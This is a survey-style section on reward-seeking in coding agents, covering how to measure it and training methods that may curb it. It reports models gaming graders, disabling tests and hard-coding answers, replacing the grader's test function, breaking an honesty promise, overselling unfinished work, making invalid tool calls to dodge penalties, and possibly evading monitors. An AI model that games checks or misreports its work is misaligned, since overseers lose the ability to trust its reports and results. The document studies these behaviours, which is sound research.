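*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell a habit from an aim. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and measures it by changing those beliefs and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

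In one experiment, researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learns that the grader prefers a certain coding style while users prefer the opposite, and the other learns the reverse. In other versions, the model developer's leadership or a fictional EU law replaces the users. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so the model has no examples of the behaviour to copy.

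One of the three styles they tested is defensive error handling, which means catching errors and returning a fallback value. The others are the choice of quotation marks and the way of building lists. If $R$ is the share of solutions with style $f$, $G$ the grader and $D$ the opposing party, the measure is

$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\, R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\, R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where logit is the log-odds, $\neg f$ is the opposite style, and the subscripts show which style each party prefers. For example, if 60% of solutions are defensive when the grader prefers defensive code and 40% when users do, the gap is 0.81. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a blind habit would give a gap near zero.

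The test includes an opposing party because a model can apply what it learns about one party to another. In an earlier version of the test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style for that reason. Without a conflict between the grader and users, a model that writes what the grader likes may assume that users like it too.

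Højmark and colleagues also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because models can recognise such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 recognised one such prompt as a test and chose the style that users preferred.

To check the method, researchers trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each version had learned to please.

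They then tested checkpoints from the training run that gave o3 its capabilities, before any safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over the three styles and 14 coding evaluations, rose during the run, though the rise was clearer in some evaluations than in others. Its preference between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed little.

The same method gave a more troubling result for honesty. The model had promised to be honest, but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise:

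| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Promise broken when they say it rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

These results are hard to explain if all habits are blind. They suggest that an agent could add an error handler partly because it thinks a grader will reward one. But the gap doesn't show how much such beliefs contribute to a habit's usual frequency. A model that wrote defensive code in 80% of solutions under one belief and 85% under the other would have a positive gap, but most of its defensive code would need another explanation.

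Another limit is that the released o3 had further training. Højmark and colleagues also couldn't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one party. In some environments, the models seldom recalled what they had learned from the documents, so the measure may underestimate reward-seeking there.

### The dispute over everyday use

Greenblatt's essay started a debate about whether the agents people use every day have such an aim. Drawing mainly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, he wrote that agents oversell their results, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He calls this "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the agent tries to look as if it has done well. He mainly blames the way developers score hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning.

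His claim is more cautious than the label. He suspects that much of the behaviour comes from a jumble of drives that worked well in training rather than from one coherent goal, and he doesn't think the models are deliberately sabotaging his work.

In *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2026) responds by distinguishing reflexes from the flexible pursuit of reward. A reflex stays the same whatever the model learns about its situation, while a model that pursues reward changes its methods as it learns what works.

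nostalgebraist thinks that in everyday use these habits are mostly reflexes. Users can convince Claude Fable 5 that one of its rhetorical tricks doesn't work on them, and it can explain why, but it still has great difficulty stopping. A model trying to please those users would drop the trick. To nostalgebraist, the faults that Greenblatt describes seem similar, because they persist even after the user has made clear that he dislikes them.

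But nostalgebraist accepts that models pursue reward in settings that resemble training or a benchmark. The essay describes an informal comparison, which it presents as an anecdote. When an agent received scores from a judge and tried to raise them, it found solutions that exploited the judge's weaknesses. When it was instead given the judge's criteria and asked to use its own judgement, its solutions were perhaps slightly worse by those criteria but much closer to what nostalgebraist wanted.

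One of the researchers behind the contrastive-belief experiment called this view "empirically wrong". The researcher argued that models fairly regularly exploit graders in ordinary coding work, and that developers commonly have models grade software design too, so everyday tasks may not be so different from training. nostalgebraist answered that models do adapt to what they think a grader wants, as the essay already says, and that the essay's claim is about when they do so. The researcher thought this was much weaker than what the essay seems to claim, and complained that it is hard to get testable predictions from the essay.

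Another reader suggested that the habits depend on how long an agent works without supervision. This reader had told agents to keep working until a few hundred tests passed, and found that they had disabled 15 tests and hard-coded the answers to 10 more. Greenblatt's experience also fits this explanation. He often runs agents for a long time without supervision, and expects far fewer problems when a person works closely with the agent on typical programming tasks. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving agents short tasks with a visible score and long tasks without one.

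Other experiments don't clearly favour either explanation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that every model tested exploited flaws in task specifications in most of eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made this more common. These results could reflect a general aim or many separate habits. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, training gave models a wide range of tricks and a slight drive to use them, but they sometimes ignored obvious shortcuts.

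However, in November 2026, Mallen, Deeb and Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported in *Towards understanding score-seeking in LLMs* that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to exploit flaws because doing so raises their score.

The evidence that agents aim for a better score is strongest where a score or grader is prominent, while nostalgebraist's examples of reflexes mostly concern style in ordinary use. The same agent might have both, rewriting a test to get a better score and writing long comments out of habit.

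### Observations that would separate the explanations

Several explanations can be true of the same habit, since a test reward can amplify what imitation started. Even so, the explanations differ on when a habit should grow and what should make it stop:

| Explanation | When the habit appears or grows | What happens if the agent learns that a person will read the work | Another sign to look for |
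|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward, blind habit | During reinforcement learning on tests | It persists | It grows much less in a copy trained on random rewards |
| Outcome reward, aim at the grader | During the same stage, along with reasoning about graders | It changes if the agent thinks the person's judgement counts as its score | It follows planted beliefs about what the grader prefers |
| Preference training | When training on judges' choices begins | It persists or grows, because judges rewarded it | It also appears in answers without code |
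| Imitation | In pretraining or fine-tuning | It changes little | It declines when developers clean the training data |
| Missing instructions or the harness | At no particular stage | It largely disappears if the agent also gets the reader's standards | It varies between harnesses that run the same model |
| Limited ability | Early, then declines as models improve | It persists even if the agent tries to avoid it | The model can't pick the cleaner of two patches |
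| Developer's choice | When the developer changes its guidelines, examples or rewards | It persists unless the reader asks for something else | The developer's guidelines ask for it |

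## Can a better training signal remove these habits?

In principle, a developer can remove an unwanted habit with a penalty larger than the extra reward the habit earns. But the developer first has to notice the habit, and then needs a program or a model that detects it in every rollout. Any mistake the detector makes gives the agent a new way to earn reward.

### Rewards for style and a charge for length

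Cursor trained Composer 2 with extra rewards for coding style and communication, which it calls auxiliary rewards. It occasionally added another during training when it noticed a new habit, such as leaving reasoning in comments. This approach deals with habits one at a time, and only once they are common enough for someone to notice. Cursor doesn't say how far each habit declined afterwards.

The length penalty is more general. For a total effort $x$, it subtracts

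$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $x$ is a weighted sum of the tokens in the rollout, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, efforts of 3, 8 and 15 units cost 2, 4 and 6. The first three units therefore cost as much as the next five, or the seven after that. Cursor chose this shape because users notice extra effort more on an easy task than on one that takes hundreds of tool calls anyway.

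Whether a habit survives the penalty depends on how much effort it takes and how much it helps. Suppose a pass is worth 1 and the penalty is $0.05C$. An extra check that takes one unit of effort then lowers the reward by 0.024 in a rollout that has used 3 units, so it must raise the chance of passing by 2.4 percentage points to make up for the penalty. In a rollout that has used 99 units, the check lowers the reward by only 0.005 and must raise the chance by 0.5 points. If it helps by about 4 points, as the comparison by Ye and colleagues suggests, it survives in both rollouts.

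Cursor found that the penalty made the model more efficient, for example by making several tool calls in parallel. It should also discourage long comments and leftover test files. But it hardly affects the catch-all handler, which adds only a few lines, and it penalizes useful explanations as much as padding. It also favors reports that don't mention unfinished work, because they are shorter.

### Correcting the step where the fault occurred

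An auxiliary reward still becomes part of one score for the whole rollout, so a single faulty tool call among hundreds hardly changes it.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added feedback at the point where the model could have done better. The training system inserts a short hint there. The model with the hint is the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. For that turn only, a KL divergence loss moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. Cursor still applies ordinary reinforcement learning to the whole rollout.

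In Cursor's example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error message and carries on. The hint lists the available tools, which makes the wrong call less likely and a valid one more likely.

The same method could work on the comments in the settings-file bug. The hint might be to use comments only for reasons that the code cannot show. If the agent starts deliberating in a comment 60% of the time without the hint and 10% with it, the update lowers the 60% towards 10% without penalizing the good diagnosis just before the comment.

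Because the teacher is the same model with a reminder, this method can teach only what the model already does when reminded. It should work for over-editing, which Zhu and colleagues found that a specific instruction reduced. It should help less with habits that persist after a user objects to them. The method would also train the effects of a bad reminder directly into the model.

Cursor used the method on behaviours ranging from coding style to communication. It says Composer 2.5 is more pleasant to work with and that existing benchmarks don't capture such qualities well, but it doesn't report how much the hints contributed.

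### Users as the source of the reward

A developer can train a model on users' reactions instead of defining good work in advance. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor does this. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model, turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the model and checks the new version on benchmarks. The cycle takes about five hours.

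In a test that compared versions of Composer 1.5 with live users, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but they come from real work. They measure quality only indirectly, since a user may keep an edit without reading it, and one who overlooks the catch-all handler won't complain about it.

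Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards by making invalid tool calls on tasks that it would probably fail, because Cursor originally discarded examples with such calls. Suppose a success is worth +1 and a failure −1, and the model has a 10% chance of success. A genuine attempt then averages −0.8, while a discarded one receives no reward or penalty. Discarded examples don't reinforce anything themselves, but the update makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely, so the alternatives, including invalid calls, become more likely. Cursor corrected this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. In this illustration, an invalid call would then receive −1, which is worse than the average for a genuine attempt.

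Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code that it didn't write. With the same values as before, an edit with a 40% chance of pleasing the user earns −0.2 on average, and a question earns 0. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in this reward stopped it from also asking when a request was clear. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the share, but doesn't say how.

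Jackson and colleagues also mention reward hacking by models that split code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score. Many such scores count the branches in each function. Cutting a function with 12 branches into four with three each improves the score, but the reader still has to follow all 12, now in four places. Jackson and colleagues don't describe a correction for this. One option would be to score the complexity of the whole change.

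None of these three habits depends on a test suite, so the problem isn't confined to rewards for passing tests. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, and that every exploit reveals a flaw in the reward. This is plausible for exploits that annoy users immediately or show up in statistics, as the falling edit rate did, but a duplicated function that wastes an hour of someone's time next year would do neither.

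### What users complain about

*The Verification Horizon* describes another way to use users' reactions, based on recorded sessions between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. A language model labelled each user message as positive, neutral or negative about the assistant's previous response. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of the messages were negative and only 3.5% were positive, because satisfied users usually went on to their next request.

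The Qwen Team then trained a model by raising the probability of responses that users liked and lowering the probability of those they disliked. This model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model trained to imitate all the recorded responses.

A judging agent also rated how the two models worked. On tasks that they failed to solve, the feedback-trained model scored 26.5% higher on communication and 34.5% higher on efficiency. On solved tasks, where the patch passed the tests, no category improved by more than 6.8%. These are the tasks that this report is about, and the smaller improvement on them may be partly due to what users complained about. Errors in execution and misunderstood requests made up 77.7% of the negative feedback, so little of it was about style.

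Simulated users could provide more feedback than real ones. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes how researchers trained an agent on deliberately vague requests from simulated users. They rewarded it for a combination of productivity, suitable initiative and attention to the user's preferences. The agent learned to ask questions only when necessary, a balance that Cursor's reward had not achieved.

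In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants trained on simulated users' reactions met more of the users' requirements than assistants trained on a separate judge's scores. These were small general-purpose assistants, not coding agents.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds simulated users of coding agents from recorded sessions. Each simulated user has the original user's intentions and criteria, so it can respond to work that the original user never saw. But the paper cites evidence that simulated users can behave differently from real ones. An agent that trains with them could learn to satisfy their preferences instead of those of real users.

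### Programs that measure quality

A program can check some aspects of code quality without running the code. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such checks as a reward. Its maintainability check was MyPy, a tool that finds missing or inconsistent type annotations in Python.

When they rewarded quality alone, the model learned to submit empty code or nothing but comments, which gave the analysis program nothing to object to. They therefore combined the two goals:

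$$R = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}$$

Here $r_{\text{quality}}$ is 1 if the program finds no defects and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{function}}$ is the share of tests passed, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Code that doesn't run gets −1.

A sum of this kind can still favour an empty file over a real attempt. With equal weights, a solution that passes 90% of its tests but lacks one annotation scores 0.45, while an empty file scores 0.5 if it counts as runnable. The sum favours real code only if the model can produce clean, mostly correct solutions often enough. Multiplying the two scores would give the empty file zero, but it would also give the nearly correct solution zero.

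Yao and colleagues report that the combined reward outperformed prompting and supervised fine-tuning in most comparisons that required both working and clean code. However, they measured the result with the same kind of program that supplied the quality reward. MyPy would accept the catch-all handler and ignores ordinary comments, so neither habit would lower the reward.

Kadam found the same limitation more widely. Some methods train a model on an analysis program's output, and others use that output to revise code repeatedly. With the same number of model calls, these methods clearly beat choosing the best of several samples only on the problems that the program counts. A model judge rated the repeatedly revised code lower for every model tested. Only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve, so most couldn't detect such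 side effects.

### When easy rewards crowd out the tests

Adding rewards can make the code less correct. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two diffusion models, which refine a whole masked program instead of writing it token by token. They combined the test reward with rewards for extractable code (format), valid syntax, similarity to a reference solution, and a good score from Pylint, a program that checks for defects and poor style. The table shows some results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. A problem counted as solved only if all three attempts passed.

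| Reward | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 14.9% | 3.6% |
| Tests, format, syntax | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| Tests, format, syntax, Pylint | 10.8% | 3.9% |
| Tests and all four extra rewards | 9.9% | 11.1% |
| Pylint only | 15.5% | 4.0% |

During training, the format and syntax rewards quickly approached their maximum while the test reward stayed low and erratic, so the total reward could rise with little improvement in correctness. Ouyang and colleagues call this reward dominance. Some combinations of rewards also made the programs longer without making them more accurate.

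The update rule suggests that the trouble comes from rewards that differ between attempts even when the test results don't, since a reward that every attempt receives equally cancels out. If all ten attempts at a problem fail, the similarity and style rewards alone determine which of them the update favours, however little weight they have. A developer could prevent the style reward from having this effect by giving it only to attempts that pass. It would then still help to choose between the two-line check and the catch-all handler, but a failed attempt would get no reward for being neat.

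Extra rewards did help Dream-Coder, which learned little from the test reward alone. Each result comes from one random seed and from models that write short programs, so the table doesn't show which combination is best in general.

Xu and colleagues group tests that reject the same patches and give more weight to groups that few patches pass, so that easy tests don't outweigh difficult ones. This makes partial credit more useful for learning correctness. Masud and colleagues likewise advise using other signals in program repair only to make feedback more frequent or training more stable, and neither recommendation addresses readability.

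### Judges with a checklist

A language model can judge qualities that neither tests nor an analysis program can measure. Developers often give the judge a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the judge's score for an answer $y$ into three parts:

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

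where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality, $B$ the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ random noise. The biases include a preference for long answers, for flattery and for answers that vouch for their own correctness. As with a faulty test suite, noise slows learning, but bias gives it a direction. If a row of checkmarks in the final report adds 0.05 to $B$, training strengthens it just as much as a real improvement worth 0.05.

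Gaps in the rubric have a similar effect. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that an answer can violate a missing criterion without losing any reward. If the rubric for the settings bug doesn't mention hidden errors, the agent loses no reward for adding the handler. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. It also notes concerns that fixed rubrics become outdated as the model changes, and that improvements may disappear when a stronger judge scores the answers.

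When the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, the judge received the source code and screenshots, and the models learned to raise their scores by writing more and more code. The team then had a program click, scroll and fill in forms in a real browser, and gave the judge a record of what happened. Code length stayed stable, and scores on test tasks were higher. The new method removed the incentive for long code because the reward now depended mainly on how the page behaved. But it works less well for qualities that a person can see only by reading the code.

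A judge that ranks models correctly may still be poor at comparing individual answers. In the web-page experiments, the checklist judges' ranking of eight models correlated well with people's ranking (0.81 to 0.91), but the judges agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Ties may account for part of the disagreement. Agreement on individual comparisons is more relevant to training, which relies on comparing attempts at the same task.

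More detailed instructions don't always help a judge. The Qwen Team also had an agent evaluate whole programs. It sometimes repaired a program before scoring it or excused failed tests. Several revisions of its instructions raised its rate of picking the best program from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a still more detailed version lowered the rate to 59.6%. "Best" meant the highest score on unit tests, so these figures don't show how well the agent judges readability.

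### Watching the whole rollout

A monitor that examines the whole rollout can detect some faults that the final code doesn't reveal. The Qwen Team's monitor checked the commands, network access, files and final patch for signs of cheating, such as opening the original fix. Matching rollouts received a penalty. During training, a reviewing agent also searched recent rollouts for new tricks, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The following averages cover three versions of SWE-bench:

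| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate was higher without the monitor, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model that cheated more. The true improvement may be smaller than the one in the table, because the monitor also decided which passes counted as clean. If the model learned a trick that the monitor missed, passes that used the trick would appear in the first row.

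Another experiment compared ways of acting on a monitor's findings. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems with a deliberate flaw. The model could replace the real tests by defining a function with the same name as the grader's test function. It did this in 0.09% of solutions before training. After 200 training steps without a countermeasure, about 79% of its solutions passed only because they had replaced the tests.

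This result may be hard to reproduce. One reader ran the published code without countermeasures and saw almost no cheating. Another confirmed that the setup worked, but had trained partly on solutions from a model that already cheated. At the initial rate of cheating, only about one in five batches of 256 solutions would contain a cheat, so chance may affect when the habit starts to grow. A difference in setup could also explain why the first reader saw so little cheating.

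The researchers tried penalizing flagged solutions and screening them out of the training update. With a perfect monitor, cheating stayed at about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Screening was slightly less effective because some correct solutions also tried to replace the tests. Those solutions stayed in the training data, so the habit continued to grow. Removing only the worst examples of a habit may therefore let milder ones reinforce it.

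Penalties can fail if the monitor makes mistakes. In one run with a 90% accurate monitor, a caught cheat earned 0.5, the same as an honest failure, and a missed cheat earned 3.5. Cheating earned $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$ on average, more than failing honestly. A larger penalty that reduced a caught cheat's reward to −0.5 would lower the average to −0.1, but it would penalize honest solutions more when the monitor flagged them by mistake.

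The third method, inoculation prompting, needs no monitor. During training, the researchers tell the model in the prompt that the cheat is acceptable, so that it associates cheating with that permission. They then remove the prompt and test whether the model still cheats. The results varied widely between runs, and in some runs the model cheated almost all the time. The wording that gave the best protection also reduced coding performance the most.

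Monitors may even encourage the habits that readers dislike. In the runs where cheating emerged, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points. In one run, the solutions grew to more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judging model made many mistakes. In another, the cheating solutions appeared to contain more comments, including some that misdescribed the code. The researchers consider these only possible signs of evasion, because each appeared in just one or two runs.

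Another researcher suggested that training on cheating solutions may have weakened the model's association between cheating and deception, rather than teaching the model to fool the monitor that reads its internal activations. A weaker association would reduce the signal that the monitor relied on. Fine-tuning on such solutions without any monitor produced a similar change. Under either explanation, developers need to test a monitor again after training a model against it.
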